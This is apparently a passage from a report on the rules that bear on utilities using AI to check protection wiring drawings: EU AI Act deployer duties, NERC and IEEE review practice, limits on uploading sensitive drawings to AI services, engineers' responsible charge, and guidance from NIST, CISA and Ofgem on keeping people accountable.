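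The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the user's duties. The utility has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance, report risks and incidents, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisational chart does not prove human oversight. The utility needs a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined point for that person to step in, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

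A full audit trail would supply much of this evidence, but the six-month minimum is far too short for tracing old drawing errors.

Vendors still lack most of the technical standards that would explain how to comply with the EU AI Act. A system that meets an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

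### What NERC and IEEE expect of a design review

NERC's reliability standards are binding on the companies they cover in the United States once FERC approves them. Several concern protection systems, but none of those in the table requires an independent review of wiring diagrams before construction.

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NERC PRC-027 | Binding | How utilities develop and review relay settings |
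| NERC PRC-005 | Binding | Maintenance and testing of protection equipment in service |
| NERC PRC-004 | Binding | Investigating and correcting misoperations |
| NERC lessons learned | Voluntary | Independent review of schematics and wiring diagrams, among other practices |
| IEEE working group reports I12 and I25 | Voluntary | Quality assurance in design (I12) and commissioning tests (I25) |

Under PRC-004, a utility that finds the cause of a misoperation normally has to prepare a plan to correct it and consider whether the same correction applies to its other protection systems. That would have helped in the transformer case, but the requirement applies only after a misoperation. A drawing review found the error on the fourth transformer before any relay had tripped, so PRC-004 did not require anyone to check the other three. A utility that uses an AI checker could set itself a stricter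 rule and search for similar circuits whenever the checker finds a confirmed defect.

NERC's advice on drawings goes further than its standards. In its July 2020 lesson on verifying AC quantities, NERC writes that engineering groups must aim to issue error-free designs and should have them independently reviewed before sending them to the field. One of its two examples is a new transformer project that left line relays with the wrong CT ratio until a disturbance revealed the mistake. NERC adds that the lesson creates no new requirements and that following it does not replace compliance with the standards.

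NERC's *Joint Commissioning Testing Webinar* (2022) similarly recommends that companies compare their acceptance testing with the I25 report. It also gives an example of good practice in which a company's commissioning group used the drawings before an outage to check which equipment the crew would isolate or short-circuit, and resolved any discrepancies before the work began. A drawing checker that assumes every test switch is in its normal service position would not cover those temporary arrangements.

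*Quality Assurance for Protection and Control Design* (the I12 report) is a working group report from IEEE's Power System Relaying Committee, whose procedures list such reports among "documents other than standards". The report predates today's AI models (NERC was recommending it in 2020), so a utility has to adapt it to them.

T&D World's *Quality Control in Protection & Control Design*, a trade white paper that recommends the IEEE report, describes a procedure in which the designer and the checker each sign a second time to confirm that every correction and comment has been resolved or included in the document. This procedure would be easy to adapt to AI checking. The AI system could add its findings to the comments, and the designer would have to resolve them like any others. Each second signature should still come from a person, because an AI system cannot take responsibility for the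 design.

### Sending drawings to an outside AI service

Protection drawings can help an attacker, so a utility has to check what it may upload before it chooses a model. Two NERC standards, CIP-004 and CIP-011, restrict access to sensitive information about the computer systems that control the high-voltage grid. Digital relays can be part of those systems. A sheet showing only current transformer wiring may not count as sensitive under these standards, but one that also shows the relays' network addresses may well count.

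The versions of the standards in force since January 2024 let a utility store protected information with an outside company, such as a cloud provider, if the utility controls who can obtain and use it. They don't specify which AI services are acceptable, so the utility has to examine each one. It should find out whether the provider keeps the drawings, uses them for training, or lets its staff or subcontractors see them.

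FERC has separate rules for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII), which includes detailed engineering designs that could help someone plan an attack. These rules mainly govern information that companies submit to the government or that the government produces, so a utility's drawing does not become CEII just because it is sensitive. But a consultant who received a CEII drawing under a confidentiality agreement has to follow that agreement, which may prohibit uploading the drawing to an AI service.

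Removing the station's name from a drawing before uploading it helps only a little, because the wiring is still visible. Removing the title block can also interfere with the check, because the block contains the sheet and revision numbers. A program on the utility's own computers could read those numbers first and then remove the block. The circuit graph and the model's prompts reveal much the same information as the drawing, so they need similar protection in the audit trail.

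A utility can avoid uploading drawings by running an open-weight model on its own computers. But a local model may miss more faults than the best hosted one, so the utility has to measure the miss rate of the model it is allowed to use.

### The engineer's responsible charge

In the United States, an engineer who seals a design takes legal responsibility for it and must have been in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) defines this as direct control and personal supervision in its model law, which is not binding but which many states draw on for their own laws. Many states exempt engineers who work on their employer's facilities, including utility staff, so some protection drawings never receive a licensed engineer's seal.

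The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has applied the same principle to AI. Its code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans not prepared under their direction and control. In Case 24-02, its ethics board considered an engineer who had used AI drafting software and reviewed the results only at a high level. The design had misaligned dimensions and lacked required safety features. The board concluded that using the software was not unethical in itself, but the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge. It also criticised the engineer for putting a client's private information into an AI service without permission.

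In a 2024 policy statement, the American Society of Civil Engineers similarly holds that AI cannot be accountable for engineering work or replace an engineer's judgement. Neither society's position is law, but a licensing board may take professional standards into account.

The NSPE case concerned AI that produced a design, so it doesn't settle how far an engineer may rely on AI that checks one. On a strict reading of personal supervision, the engineer would have to retrace every circuit, and the checker would save almost no time. But engineers already seal designs that rely on short-circuit software without repeating its calculations by hand. They can defend this because they understand the method, know its limits and can test the results.

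That defence is fairly strong for a deterministic verifier that shows the whole circuit behind each pass, but much weaker for a model that outputs only "compliant". An engineer who seals a drawing mainly because of such an output would have trouble showing direct control over the work.

### Official guidance on AI in infrastructure

Government guidance on AI in infrastructure is mostly voluntary and mostly about systems that run equipment. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) fits a drawing checker best because it covers AI of any kind. It advises organisations to document their test data and measures, and to test a system under conditions similar to those of its intended use. For a checker, that means an acceptance test on the utility's own drawings. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so the framework does not specify an acceptable miss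 rate.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. The agencies warn against letting large language models make safety decisions in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, and advise operators to keep people responsible for the outcome.

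A design-stage checker has no connection to the control system, so this advice applies only indirectly. But if the checker wrongly passes a drawing, a relay wired from it will later perform its safety function using a faulty signal. The agencies' caution therefore supports continuing to have an engineer review the circuits where a missed error would do the most damage.

Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in 2025. The guidance recommends clear accountability, risk assessment and staff competence in proportion to the risk of each use. It creates no new legal duties, and companies' existing licence and safety obligations still apply when they use AI. A British network company therefore could not excuse unsafe wiring by showing that an AI system had passed the drawing.
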